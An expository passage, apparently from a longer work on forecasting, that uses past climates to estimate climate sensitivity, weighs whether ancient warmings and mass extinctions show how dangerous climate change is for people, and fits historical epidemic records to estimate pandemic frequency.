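where ΔF is the forcing, ΔT is the warming, and ΔN is the imbalance that remains. Once the climate has settled, ΔN is zero, so λ = −ΔF / ΔT. In a stable climate λ is negative, and the closer it is to zero, the more the planet warms. Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of about 4.0 W/m², so climate sensitivity is −4.0 / λ.

The Pliocene epoch is a useful test case. During a warm interval 3.3 to 3.0 million years ago, the air held nearly as much carbon dioxide as it does now. Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2026), in *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming*, use a recent estimate that the world was then 4.1 °C warmer than before industrialisation. Greenhouse gases supplied about 2.2 W/m² of forcing. Smaller ice sheets, more vegetation and different coastlines supplied about 1.7 W/m², for a total of 3.9. Therefore

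λ = −3.9 / 4.1 = −0.95, and climate sensitivity = 4.0 / 0.95 = 4.2 °C.

The estimate of climate sensitivity depends heavily on each input. Older studies put the Pliocene warming at about 3 °C, which with the same forcing gives a sensitivity of only 3.1 °C. So revising a temperature from three million years ago by one degree changes the estimate for today by about one degree. If we ignored the ice sheets, vegetation and coastlines and attributed all 4.1 °C of warming to greenhouse gases, the estimated sensitivity would be 7.5 °C.

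### Why the Pliocene exaggerates modern sensitivity

This calculation assumes that a given amount of forcing warmed the Pliocene as much as it would warm the world today. Cooper and colleagues found that the same forcing warmed the Pliocene more, because of where the warming occurred.

Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so its forcing is fairly even across the globe. The other Pliocene forcings were concentrated in particular regions. A smaller Antarctic ice sheet changed the circulation of the Southern Ocean, while closed Arctic straits and a smaller Greenland ice sheet helped warm the North Atlantic. Relative to the rest of the world, both oceans therefore warmed more than climate models predict for carbon dioxide alone.

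Extra warmth in these oceans affects low clouds, which cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. When the tropical western Pacific warms, rising air carries the heat high into the atmosphere. Warm air above cooler air is stable, which helps low clouds persist. When oceans far from the tropics warm more than the western Pacific, the air becomes less stable and the clouds shrink. More sunlight then reaches the sea and warms it further.

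The last ice age has a similar problem, as Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2024) showed in *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates*. The Last Glacial Maximum, about 21,000 years ago, was when the ice sheets were largest, and they accounted for roughly half of the forcing. They altered winds and reflected sunlight, which made the North Pacific and North Atlantic especially cold. Low clouds increased there and cooled the planet further. A forecaster who ignored these patterns would overestimate modern sensitivity from both the hot period and the cold one, and would be falsely reassured by the agreement between the two estimates.

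### How the correction works

To measure the effect, Cooper and colleagues first needed maps of Pliocene sea temperatures. Nobody can measure these temperatures directly, so researchers estimate them from indirect evidence, called proxies, such as the chemistry of fossil shells. The team made its maps using data assimilation, a method that adjusts a range of simulated climates to fit the proxies, giving more weight to the more reliable proxies.

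The researchers then put the maps into five computer models of the atmosphere. They fixed the sea temperatures and sea ice to match each map and kept greenhouse gases and other forcings at modern levels. Any change in the planet's energy balance therefore came from the change in surface temperatures. They divided the change in energy balance by the global warming to get λ for the Pliocene, then did the same with a map of the warming expected from doubled carbon dioxide. The difference between the two values of λ averaged −0.37 W/m² per degree and was negative in all five models.

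Adding the difference to the Pliocene feedback gives

λ = −0.95 − 0.37 = −1.32, and climate sensitivity = 4.0 / 1.32 = 3.0 °C.

The correction lowers the simple estimate by more than a degree. The paper's full calculation also allows for uncertainty in the inputs and for feedbacks that strengthen over many centuries. It lowers the value that best fits the Pliocene evidence from 3.7 °C to 2.7 °C.

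The direction of the correction is much more certain than its size. Its standard deviation is 0.32, nearly as large as the correction itself. In the simple calculation, moving the correction one standard deviation either way gives a sensitivity from 2.4 to 4.0 °C. Much of this uncertainty comes from the Southern Ocean, where proxies are sparse.

As in Steel's example of the rats and mice, the researchers compared the Pliocene and the present only at the step where the two were likely to respond differently. They still needed some knowledge of the target. No one has observed a world that has settled after a doubling of carbon dioxide, so they took the modern map from simulations. Using other simulated warming patterns changed the final estimate of sensitivity by no more than 0.1 °C.

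### How far the estimate moves

Cooper and colleagues combined the corrected Pliocene and ice-age evidence with temperature records since about 1870 and with what scientists know about individual feedbacks. The table compares the result with an earlier assessment by the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) and another by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science.

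| Estimate of climate sensitivity | Central value | 66% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| WCRP, 2020 | 3.1 °C | 2.6–3.9 °C | 2.3–4.7 °C |
| IPCC, 2021 | 3 °C | 2.5–4.0 °C | 2.0–5.0 °C |
| Ice age alone, corrected (2024) | 2.4 °C | 1.7–3.5 °C | 1.4–5.0 °C |
| All evidence, both periods corrected (2026) | 2.8 °C | 2.4–3.4 °C | 2.1–4.0 °C |

The central estimate of climate sensitivity barely changes, but the upper end of the 90% range falls by 0.7 to 1 °C. This matters because recent reconstructions of the Pliocene and the ice age had seemed to imply a sensitivity near 5 °C. Those estimates used the new global average temperatures without correcting for where the warming or cooling occurred.

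No single ancient period could produce such a narrow range. If we first assume that every sensitivity from 0 to 20 °C is equally likely, the Pliocene alone gives a 90% range of 1.9 to 12.9 °C, even after the correction. Under the same assumption, all the evidence together gives 2.3 to 4.6 °C, so the upper limit still depends somewhat on the starting assumption.

Combining estimates from different periods can also make us overconfident if they share errors. The Pliocene and ice-age corrections use the same atmosphere models and similar methods for making the maps. Cooper and colleagues estimated how closely the errors were related and included this in the calculation. Treating them as unrelated would have changed the result by less than 0.1 °C.

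The correction has a smaller effect on warming this century. On an intermediate emissions path, it lowers the median forecast for 2081–2100 from 2.7 to 2.5 °C above pre-industrial levels, and the top of the 90% range from 3.5 to 3.2 °C. The effect is smaller because climate sensitivity measures eventual warming, much of which the oceans delay until after 2100. Observed warming also limits the range of plausible forecasts, regardless of the Pliocene evidence.

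The forecast assumes that the ice sheets survive this century. If the West Antarctic ice sheet later collapsed, the Southern Ocean might warm as it did in the Pliocene, and the feedbacks that the correction removes could return. The difference between the Pliocene and the present is therefore a good reason to lower a forecast for 2100, but a much weaker reason to lower one for 3000.

### Why the longest record gives a larger number

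Judd, Tierney and colleagues (2024) examined a much longer record in *A 485-million-year history of Earth's surface temperature*. They found that the global average ranged from 11 to 36 °C and rose by about 8 °C for each doubling of carbon dioxide. Although this figure seems to imply a far more sensitive climate, they call it "apparent" Earth system sensitivity and say that it is not comparable with ordinary climate sensitivity.

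One reason is that the figure includes slow feedbacks. In the Pliocene calculation, we counted the smaller ice sheets as a forcing, which separated their effect from carbon dioxide's. Judd and colleagues compared temperature with carbon dioxide alone. If extra carbon dioxide melts an ice sheet over thousands of years and the bare ground then absorbs more sunlight, their figure includes that warming. This may be right for forecasting the very distant future, but most of the warming from these feedbacks would come long after 2100.

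The figure also depends on other influences on temperature cancelling out. The sun has brightened by about 4.2% since the start of the record. Other things being equal, this adds 9.8 W/m², as much as two and a half doublings of carbon dioxide. The early part of the record should therefore be much colder than later periods with similar carbon dioxide levels, but it is not. Judd and colleagues suggest that the early Earth reflected less sunlight, or that its air contained more of other greenhouse gases such as methane. Either is possible, but nobody has established what happened. A change of only 0.03 in the fraction of sunlight reflected would be enough. The relationship between carbon dioxide and temperature also disappears between about 252 and 66 million years ago, perhaps because the estimates of ancient carbon dioxide are poor.

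Finally, the record is too coarse to show how temperatures change within a century. Its 85 time slices average nearly six million years each. RealClimate (2024), a blog written by climate scientists, notes that the method was designed for long-term reconstruction, not short-term variability.

Suppose carbon dioxide levels off at 550 parts per million, nearly twice the pre-industrial level of 284. That is log₂(550/284), or 0.95, doublings. Carbon dioxide alone would then warm the world by 7.6 °C if each doubling adds 8 °C, but by 2.7 °C if each adds 2.8 °C. Using the 8 °C figure in a forecast for 2100 would be a serious mistake, even if the 485-million-year record were perfectly accurate.

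### Testing models outside the present

Ancient climates can also expose errors in forecasting models. Feulner (2026), in *Don't Forget the Past!*, points out that modellers usually tune and check climate models against present-day observations. A model that reproduces today's climate may still be wrong about a much warmer one. Past climates are never perfect analogues of the future, but they let us test a model under conditions it was not tuned for.

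Simulations of the ice age have exposed problems in some climate models. The American model CESM2, which has a climate sensitivity of 5.6 °C, simulates an ice age 11.3 °C colder than pre-industrial times, while the reconstructions that Cooper and colleagues use show cooling of about 6 °C. Several models with high climate sensitivity fail this test even though they can simulate warm periods such as the Pliocene, so a model that reproduces one ancient climate may still get another wrong.

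These tests have two weaknesses. Reconstructions made by data assimilation already contain information from models, so a model may match one partly because similar models helped to produce it. And once modellers adjust a model to reproduce the ice age, the ice age is no longer an independent test of it.

In *Snowball Earth transitions from Last Glacial Maximum conditions*, Renoult, Sagoo and colleagues (2026) rely on the fact that the Earth did not freeze over during the recent ice ages, rather than on reconstructed temperatures. It apparently did freeze over more than 635 million years ago, with sea ice persisting in the tropics. The standard explanation is that ice reflects sunlight, which cools the planet and produces more ice. Below a certain temperature, this feedback outweighs everything that opposes it.

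Renoult and colleagues sharply cut carbon dioxide in a climate model and found that runaway cooling begins when the global average temperature falls to around 0 °C, roughly 15 °C below the pre-industrial level. Existing models with higher sensitivity generally simulate a colder ice age. The researchers extended this relationship and estimated that the ice age would have reached the threshold at a sensitivity of 6.2 °C, with a 5–95% range of 3.9 to 8.4 °C. Since the planet did not freeze, they consider a higher sensitivity implausible.

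People might not have survived a frozen planet, so this is also a survival record. If Thomas is right about the anthropic shadow, the record needs no correction for that. A bigger problem is that few models have simulated such a freeze. A second model behaved similarly in one test, but some related models can settle into a partly frozen state instead. Lowering the threshold to −5 °C raises the cap to 7.6 °C, a fairly small change for such a large shift. The cap is too loose to improve on the range Cooper and colleagues give, but it doesn't rely on the same proxies, and it makes the most extreme sensitivities harder to believe.

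### Which past climate will the future resemble?

Climate sensitivity is a single number for the whole planet, but people also want to know whether the future climate of a particular place has any precedent. *Pliocene and Eocene provide best analogs for near-future climates* (Burke, Williams and colleagues, 2018) compared simulated future climates with simulations of six past periods: the early Eocene (about 50 million years ago), the Pliocene warm interval, the last warm period between ice ages (129,000 to 116,000 years ago), the middle of the present warm period (6,000 years ago), the years around 1850, and 1940–1970.

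The researchers described each patch of land by its average temperature and total precipitation in December–February and in June–August. For every decade from 2020 to 2280, they searched all six periods for the closest match to each patch's projected climate, anywhere on land. A future climate in Canada could therefore match an ancient one in Africa.

Closeness is hard to define because temperature and rainfall have different units, and some of the four numbers tend to rise and fall together. Burke and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance, which is usually written

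d = √[(b − a)ᵀ S⁻¹ (b − a)].

Here a and b are the lists of four numbers for the past and future climates, and S measures how much each number varies and how strongly they vary together. S⁻¹ divides by this variation, which puts the numbers on one scale and gives unusual combinations more weight.

Suppose we use only the two temperatures, each with a standard deviation of 10 °C across the data and a correlation of 0.8 between them. A place 10 °C warmer than its match in both seasons is at a distance of 1.05, while one 10 °C warmer in one season and 10 °C colder in the other is at a distance of 3.16. The individual differences are the same size, but the second distance is larger because that combination is much rarer.

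Burke and colleagues compared the climates of 1970–2000 with those from before industrialisation to decide when a match was too poor to count. They set the limit at the difference that only 1% of modern places exceeded. A future climate beyond that limit is a no-analogue state, meaning it has no close match in the record they used.

Under very high emissions (RCP8.5), the Pliocene becomes the most common source of matches by 2030, and the Eocene overtakes it by about 2140–2150. The share of land with no close match reaches 2.1% in 2100 and 8.7% in 2280, though the 2280 figure ranges from 5.2% to 15.3% across models. These places are mostly hot and wet, and many are in eastern and south-eastern Asia, northern Australia and the coastal Americas.

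The 2030 date means that more patches of land will have their closest match in the Pliocene than in any of the other five periods. It does not mean that the world will soon be as hot as the Pliocene. Global warming will be only about 1.5 °C around then, compared with the 4.1 °C that Cooper and colleagues use for the Pliocene. Even in 2280, the Eocene accounts for just 44% of the matches.

The results also depend on which past periods are included. If the distance measure and the limit stay the same, adding a period can reduce the amount of unmatched land but not increase it, because every place keeps its old match unless the new period has a closer one. Earlier studies that compared the future only with recent climates found far more land without a match. Burke and colleagues left out the Miocene, although Feulner lists the climate of about 15 million years ago among those the future may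 resemble. Including the Miocene would probably change some of the Pliocene and Eocene matches.

The reference class problem arises here too, but we can say how a wider class would change the answer. The Eocene was the warmest lasting climate of the past 66 million years, so a place with no match in the Eocene probably has none in that whole span. Judd and colleagues' record includes even hotter periods before that span, which might supply a few more matches. A match covers only four seasonal averages and leaves out heatwaves and the speed of change.

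### How likely is the high-emissions path?

Few researchers now expect emissions as high as those in RCP8.5. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out the emissions paths for the next round of climate modelling. They judge that the emissions in RCP8.5's successor "have become implausible" because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies, and recent emissions have been lower than in that path. Even in their own highest path, governments abandon many of those policies.

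Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the old and new paths through the same simple climate model. RCP8.5 gave 4.9 °C of warming by 2100, against 3.3 °C for the new highest path and 2.9 °C if current policies continue. Burke and colleagues' results for RCP4.5, a lower path, are therefore a better guide to the climate under current policies. On that path, the Pliocene becomes the most common match by 2040 and remains so. Less than 1.5% of land ever lacks a close match.

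Hotter climates are still possible. In RCP4.5, greenhouse gas levels eventually stabilise, but under current policies the planet would keep warming after 2100. Hausfather puts the chance of passing 4 °C by 2150 at about 25% under current policies and 60% on the new highest path. WCRP's *cmip7 scenarios explainer* says warming on the highest path could exceed 4 °C by 2100. Van Vuuren and colleagues call plausibility a subjective judgement, give no probabilities for their paths, and accept that emissions could fall outside them.

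Replacing RCP8.5 with the new highest emissions path lowers the top projection for 2100 by 1.6 °C, while correcting the ancient temperature patterns lowers the median projection on a mid-range path by 0.2 °C. Better reconstructions of the Pliocene can improve our estimate of how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide causes, but forecasting emissions requires evidence about energy prices and government policy.

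## Do past warmings and mass extinctions show how dangerous climate change is for people?

Even with an accurate forecast of how warm the world will get, we would still need to work out how the warmth will affect people. Halstead and a group led by Luke Kemp both looked for an answer in the distant past. They used much the same record but reached nearly opposite conclusions.

In the full version of *Climate change and longtermism*, Halstead examines which life forms died out in each past warm period. In the 80 million years up to the early Jurassic, extinction events killed an average of 15–20% of all genera (groups of closely related species). In the 145 million years since the Jurassic ended, the average has been about 5%, and only the event that killed the dinosaurs, which most researchers attribute to an asteroid, exceeded 15%. Several of the hottest periods on record occurred during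 those 145 million years of lower extinction.

| Period | When | Warmer than pre-industrial by | Carbon dioxide (parts per million) | Known losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the Permian | 252 million years ago | 17 °C | 3,000 | About 90% of marine species, and many on land |
| Mid-Cretaceous | 90 million years ago | 20 °C | 1,000 | No clear rise in extinctions |
| PETM | 56 million years ago | 17 °C | 2,300 | Many single-celled species on the deep-sea floor |
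| Early Eocene | 50 million years ago | 14 °C | 1,800 | No mass extinction |
| Mid-Miocene | 16 million years ago | 7 °C | 500 | No major extinction |

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) write that climate change played a role in all five mass extinctions of the past 540 million years, and in the collapse or transformation of numerous societies. Carbon is now entering the air faster than at any time in the geological record, and by 2100 it may pass thresholds that set off earlier mass extinctions. They also worry that climate change could start wars, cause several systems to fail at once, or prevent humanity from recovering from another catastrophe. They give no probability for any of this, and mainly ask for more research on the worst cases.

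Kemp and colleagues start from extinctions and look for climate change, while Halstead starts from warm periods and looks for extinctions. Both can be right about the facts, because climate change can accompany most mass extinctions even if most warm periods pass without one. Halstead's approach is more useful for forecasting the effects of our own warming, since that requires the chance of disaster given warming. But Halstead's result is reassuring partly because the count starts after the worst cases. Counting all 540 million years gives a higher frequency, so we need a reason to prefer one reference class to the other.

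The two sides also focus on different harms, which include runaway heating that leaves nothing alive, the extinction of species, the failure of farming, and the collapse of societies. Rocks and fossils are good evidence about runaway heating and fairly good evidence about species. They are much weaker evidence about farms and cities, which have existed only in the stable climate of the last 12,000 years. Halstead conceded in an exchange with a critic that precedent is of limited use, because climate change has never caused human extinction and selection effects complicate the record.

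### Runaway heating

According to Halstead, models suggest that a runaway greenhouse would require at least 3,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Burning all recoverable fossil fuels might raise the concentration to 1,600, and current policies would lead to about 600 by 2100. During the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum (PETM), carbon dioxide reached roughly 2,300 parts per million without causing a runaway greenhouse.

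The sun has brightened since the PETM, which affects the comparison with today. If it brightened steadily, the figures from Judd and colleagues imply that the extra sunlight adds about 1.1 W/m², a little over a quarter of the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. The PETM's 2,300 parts per million therefore had the same warming effect as about 1,900 would have today, which is still more than the worst case. Estimates of PETM carbon dioxide go as low as 1,400, equivalent to about 1,150 today. That is below the worst case but nearly twice the level expected under current policies.

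This is strong evidence against heating that never stops, but not against a large jump that then levels off. Kemp and colleagues cite simulations in which low clouds over the oceans break up, adding about 8 °C of warming. Halstead puts the threshold for this at about 1,200 parts per million, and thinks such a jump could plausibly kill hundreds of millions of people. The ancient record contains several stable hothouses, so it is consistent with an abrupt jump followed by a stable hothouse. The main reason to doubt such a jump is that emissions now look unlikely to rise enough to reach the threshold.

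### Why were the oldest extinctions the worst?

The end-Permian extinction is the most frightening precedent for global warming. Volcanoes in Siberia released 30 to 40 trillion tonnes of carbon, at least ten times the amount in all recoverable fossil fuels. The sea off South China warmed from 20 °C to a peak of 40 °C.

Halstead argues that carbon dioxide explains the deaths at sea but probably not those on land. Warm water holds less oxygen, and dissolved carbon dioxide makes the sea more acidic, which harms animals with shells. On land, halogen gases were the more likely cause. The Siberian magma happened to break through beds of salt, releasing halogens that destroyed the ozone layer and exposed plants and animals to ultraviolet light. Burning coal and oil does not do this. If Halstead is right, the salt is what Bartha calls a critical difference, and the land extinctions are not a good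 guide to the effects of present-day warming.

Halstead also points to the breakup of Pangaea, the supercontinent that contained most land until about 180 million years ago. The connection between warming and mass extinction disappears after that.

The halogen theory is plausible but unproven. Paul Wignall, a palaeontologist whom Halstead quotes, calls the land extinctions a puzzle and asks why halogens would have killed so much only while Pangaea existed, since later eruptions should have released them too. Researchers also looked for something special about Pangaea because they already knew that extinctions had been worse then, so the theory's fit with the dates is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. And the theory gives no reason to worry less about the oceans, where Halstead agrees that carbon dioxide did great damage.

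### How fast did carbon enter the air in the PETM?

The PETM happened after Pangaea broke up and involved a large release of carbon, so it is the precedent people cite most often for modern warming. Its value as a precedent depends on how fast the carbon was released. Rocks of that age are hard to date to within a few thousand years, but *Anthropogenic carbon release rate unprecedented during the past 66 million years* (Zeebe, Ridgwell and Zachos, 2016) presents a way to estimate the speed without dating the layers.

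One study used a core of sediment from Millville, New Jersey. The mix of carbon isotopes in each layer shows how much new carbon had entered the sea and air, and the mix of oxygen isotopes shows the temperature. Because oceans heat up slowly, a quick release of carbon would make the temperature signal trail behind the carbon signal. A slower release would leave a smaller gap relative to the length of the event.

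In the core, the two signals change almost together. The onset of the PETM takes up 24.8 cm of sediment, with a sample every 0.234 cm on average, and the researchers concluded that any gap between the signals was at most two samples long. If the onset took 2,000 years, two samples would cover about 38 years. But in a climate model, a release over 2,000 years makes temperature lag by about 135 years, so 2,000 years is too short. With a longer release, the modelled lag gets closer to the time covered by two samples. In the most favourable simulation, the two are equal, at about 75 years, when the release takes about 4,000 years.

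The initial release was probably 2.5 to 4.5 trillion tonnes of carbon. Spread over at least 4,000 years, that is at most 0.6 to 1.1 billion tonnes a year, depending on the total. People released about 10 billion tonnes in 2014. Zeebe and colleagues concluded that nothing in the past 66 million years matches the modern rate and that we have entered a state with no past analogue.

The limit applies to the sustained rate, because each sample averages about 40 years and the core might not show shorter bursts. Bowen and colleagues (2015) had argued in *Two massive, rapid releases of carbon*, using a Wyoming record, that the carbon came in two pulses. Zeebe and colleagues reply that the New Jersey core should then show the carbon signal reversing midway through the onset, and it does not.

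Another method points to a shorter onset. According to Skeptical Science, Sandy Kirtland Turner and Andy Ridgwell compared carbon isotopes on land and at sea. The shift is larger on land because the ocean takes time to absorb extra carbon from the air, and a faster release widens the difference. Their best match was an onset of less than about 3,000 years. *New constraints on the duration of the onset of the PETM* (Nelissen, Bats and colleagues, 2026) says that published estimates still range from a few hundred to several thousand years, so the release rate remains unclear.

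The estimated rate depends heavily on how long the release is assumed to have lasted. If the same amount of carbon came out over 1,000 years, the rate was 2.5 to 4.5 billion tonnes a year, up to nearly half the modern rate. Over 300 years, it would have been 8 to 15 billion tonnes a year, making the PETM a close match for today. The evidence better supports an onset lasting thousands of years, so the modern rate is probably several times faster, though it may not be ten times faster.

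### What the PETM killed, and what it disrupted

The PETM killed few species for such a large warming. The known extinctions were among foraminifera, single-celled organisms with shells. One estimate is that 35–50% of the foraminifera species living on the deep-sea floor died out. Plankton became scarce in hot water near Nigeria. On land, many mammals, including the ancestors of horses, evolved to be about a third smaller, probably because small bodies lose heat more easily. Halstead writes that ecosystems on land flourished during the period.

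New evidence from Norway suggests that description is too optimistic. In *Widespread terrestrial ecosystem disruption at the onset of the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum*, Nelissen, Willard and colleagues (2026) counted pollen and spores in sediment with layers fine enough to separate individual years. Conifer forest gave way to ferns within 300 years at most. Conifer pollen fell from more than 100,000 grains per gram of sediment to fewer than 200. Charcoal and eroded soil point to fires and floods. Ferns also spread around the North Sea, in Spitsbergen, on the American east coast and in southern Australia, though the dating there is less precise. Mature forest took thousands of years to return.

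A count of extinctions would include almost none of this, because the conifers survived somewhere and came back. But a few thousand years of fire and erosion would have been a catastrophe for anyone who depended on those forests and soils. So the PETM can be good evidence that species survive warming without being good evidence that a particular region stays fit to live in.

The speed of warming may also matter for species. Warming of 5 °C over 10,000 years is 0.05 °C a century, and Halstead expects about 2 °C a century on a middling emissions path, which is 40 times faster. Plants and animals that move towards the poles to stay in a suitable climate may not keep up. Zeebe and colleagues predict far more extinctions than in the PETM, but they infer this from the difference in speed, and there is no fossil record to check it against.

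### Is there a threshold for mass extinction?

Kemp and colleagues take their warning about thresholds from the geophysicist Daniel Rothman. In *Thresholds of catastrophe in the Earth system* (2017), he analysed 31 disturbances of the carbon cycle over the past 542 million years to work out what separates deadly carbon releases from harmless ones. He proposed that slow disturbances lead to mass extinction if they exceed a critical rate, and fast ones if they exceed a critical size.

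A bath with an open drain works in a similar way. If the tap runs for hours, the bath overflows only when water comes in faster than it drains. If someone empties a barrel into it, little water drains in time, so only the volume matters. Modern emissions are like the barrel. Rothman put the critical size at about 310 billion tonnes of carbon added to the oceans, roughly what people will probably have added by 2100. He did not expect a mass extinction by then, since the consequences would take thousands of years to develop.

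The proposal is interesting but weak support for a forecast. The ancient disturbances mostly lasted thousands of years or longer, so the threshold for a release lasting a century or two comes from theory rather than observed cases. Rothman also needed to know how long each disturbance lasted, which geologists still dispute even for the PETM, one of the best studied. The largest carbon releases also came from huge eruptions. If halogens or other volcanic gases caused many of the deaths, a large carbon disturbance may be a sign of a deadly eruption rather than the cause of the extinction, and crossing the same threshold by burning coal would have different results.

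### A faster warming, with people in it

Halstead answers the objection about speed with the end of the last ice age, when some regions warmed as fast as any region is likely to warm this century. Parts of Europe warmed by 2 to 5 °C in 200 years or less, and ice cores suggest that Greenland warmed by more than 10 °C in 20 to 60 years. Very few plant species seem to have died out, and most shifted their ranges instead.

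This is better evidence than the PETM in that the species were largely the same as today's and local warming was comparably fast. But the planet as a whole warmed much more slowly than its fastest-warming regions, and migrating plants did not have to cross farmland and motorways.

Large mammals did far worse. North America lost more than 30 genera, including its mammoths, camels and horses, and South America lost every mammal heavier than a tonne. Halstead is over 90% confident that human hunters were the main cause. The extinctions on each continent followed the arrival of people and mostly affected the largest animals, and many of the lost genera had already survived a dozen or more similar climate changes.

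That is a strong case against climate as the sole cause, but the climate may still have harmed animals that people were also hunting. Their survival through earlier warmings was a poor guide to their chances once humans arrived. Wild species today also face warming together with hunting, pollution and habitat loss.

### Can farming cope outside its usual climate?

The deep record contains no cases involving farming, which did not exist in the Eocene. Our ancestors lived through ice ages and rapid warmings in small groups of hunters and gatherers who could move elsewhere. This is good evidence that humans can survive such changes, but not that eight billion people can be fed through them.

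Kemp and colleagues point out that large farming societies arose only after the climate became stable about 12,000 years ago, and that people have since been most concentrated where the yearly average temperature is around 13 °C. The world has not stayed more than 2 °C above its pre-industrial temperature for long in the past 2.6 million years. Under a medium-high scenario for emissions and population, about 2 billion people would live in places with a yearly average above 29 °C by 2070, compared with 30 million now.

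The timing is only weak evidence that farming needs a stable climate. The ice age was also colder and drier in many places, and its air held only about 180 parts per million of carbon dioxide, which slows plant growth. Any of these could have kept people from farming. A hotter future won't have the cold or the low carbon dioxide, though some regions will become drier. The concentration of people around 13 °C also doesn't show that they cannot prosper at other temperatures, since South Asia supports an enormous population at averages closer to 25 °C.

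The useful evidence on farming comes from modern crops. In one study that Kemp and colleagues cite, maize production in the top four producing regions has an estimated 7% chance of falling by more than 10% in a given year with 2 °C of warming, and an 86% chance with 4 °C. Halstead relies on other projections, in which better farming methods leave the average person with more food than today even at 4 °C. These findings can both be true, because the average food supply can rise while bad years get worse. People starve in the bad years, so the maize figures are more relevant to the risk of catastrophe.

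### Societies that collapsed and societies that didn't

Kemp and colleagues note that even fairly small regional climate changes have accompanied the transformation or collapse of past human societies, and that some of those societies had already shown signs of declining resilience. They advise care in applying these cases to the present, and recommend studying how the effects of a drought or cold spell vary with population density, inequality and type of government.

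Halstead accepts that climate contributed to some of these crises but doubts that we can learn much from them about a global collapse. The crises were local, and most involved cooling, not warming. The damage came mainly through failed harvests, at a time when more than nine in ten workers farmed. Climate and upheaval were also no longer linked by the time of the industrial revolution, as we would expect if wealth and trade protect people.

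The historical evidence is also biased because researchers tend to study collapses rather than uneventful survival. Suppose we had complete records of 200 societies, of which 120 suffered a severe drought. Fifteen of the 120 collapsed, as did five of the other 80. Someone who studied only the 20 collapses would find drought in 75% of them and might conclude that drought usually destroys a society. The full records would show that drought doubled the risk of collapse, from about 6% to about 13%, but that seven in eight of the societies it struck survived. Collapses can also be undercounted, since small societies that died out may have left nothing to study.

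Historians have begun to correct for this. In *Towards a rigorous understanding of societal responses to climate change* (2021), Dagomar Degroot and colleagues criticised their field for such biases and examined societies that endured past climate changes or even prospered. Some took advantage of the new conditions, and others relied on trade, reformed their institutions or moved. The Dutch Republic, for example, thrived during some of the coldest decades of the seventeenth century, partly because its merchants stored grain and sold it at high prices when harvests failed elsewhere.

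The Dutch case shows that a society can do well in a worsening climate, but not every country could do so the same way at once, because merchants can only bring in grain that another country has to spare. Halstead's best guess is that the indirect effects of climate change, mainly through war, have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the estimates from his models rarely exceed 1 in 1,000. But he admits that there is almost no research on many of the quantities in those models. Modern trade gives most countries more protection from a bad harvest than any ancient society had, but it also exposes them to distant crop failures and export bans. Researchers would learn more about which effect is stronger when several major harvests fail together by studying recent food price shocks than by studying another ancient drought.

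## Does the history of epidemics bound the next pandemic?

Epidemics have struck farming societies and cities many times, so their history offers enough cases to count and is closer to our own situation than the fossil record. British officials relied on a simple count before COVID-19. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, quotes their 2018 briefing to a new health secretary, in which they put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year because there had been three in the twentieth century.

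That base rate comes from three cases, and adding the influenza pandemic of 1977 would raise it to 4%. It also doesn't measure how many people would die or how likely a pandemic of some other disease is, both of which longer records can help estimate.

### Four centuries of epidemics

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, listed 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. They stopped in 1945 because they wanted to see how diseases behave without vaccines and effective treatments. They found figures for both deaths and duration for only 182 of the epidemics. Another 108 killed fewer than 10,000 people each, and the remaining 105 have no recorded death toll.

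The researchers measured each epidemic's intensity, meaning its deaths per year as a share of the world's population. The influenza pandemic of 1918–20, usually called the Spanish flu, killed about 32 million people by the estimate they use, or 5.7 per thousand a year. They found that the chance of an epidemic exceeding intensity *i*, in deaths per thousand people a year, closely follows

H(*i*) = 0.38 × [1 + 1.40 × (*i* − 0.001) / 0.0113]^(−1/1.40).

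The 0.38 is the share of epidemics above a minimum intensity of 0.001. The exponent, about −0.71, determines how quickly the chance falls as intensity rises. Among the most intense epidemics, one that is ten times as intense as another is only about five times rarer. For the Spanish flu, the formula gives 0.0035, or about one epidemic in 285.

The yearly risk also depends on how many epidemics there are each year, which varied ninefold over the period. Marani and colleagues therefore kept the formula fixed but let the number of epidemics change. Their figures imply about three epidemics a year around 1918, and at that rate we would expect one as intense as the Spanish flu every 91 years. In 2000–2019 there was less than one a year, which raises the expected wait to 400 years. An analysis that assumed a constant rate of epidemics would have given 235 years for both periods.

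The wait between severe epidemics may get shorter. Other researchers have found that new diseases emerged increasingly often between 1940 and 2000. If the present rate tripled, an epidemic like the Spanish flu would occur about once every 127 years.

COVID-19 is harder to place on the curve. Using official deaths up to mid-2021, Marani and colleagues put its intensity at 0.33 deaths per thousand people a year, a level we should expect about every 59 years. But without lockdowns and other measures, deaths in some countries might have been eight times higher, and a pandemic that intense would come about every 209 years. Official counts also missed many deaths. Hallett gives a worldwide toll of about 22 million, and if most of those people died within three years, then by the formula COVID-19 was roughly a once-in-a-century event.

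News reports often quoted a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19. That is the chance over a 100-year lifetime. It uses the 209-year estimate, so it refers to a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 might have been without countermeasures. The 59-year estimate would give 82%. Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought* mistakenly applies the 38% to roughly the first two decades of life for someone born in 2000.

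Other forecasters simulate pandemics instead of fitting a curve to old ones. The report *Global health 2050* (2024) describes how Madhav and colleagues used historical and biological data to generate tens of thousands of possible respiratory pandemics. In a chapter of *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response*, they estimate the annual chance of a death toll like COVID-19's at 2–3%.

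| Event | Chance per year | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza pandemic of any severity | 3% | British officials, 2018 |
| Death toll like COVID-19's | 2–3% | Madhav and colleagues |
| Intensity of COVID-19, using official deaths | 1.7% | Marani and colleagues |
| Intensity of COVID-19 without countermeasures | 0.5% | Marani and colleagues |
| Intensity of the Spanish flu | 0.25% | Marani and colleagues |

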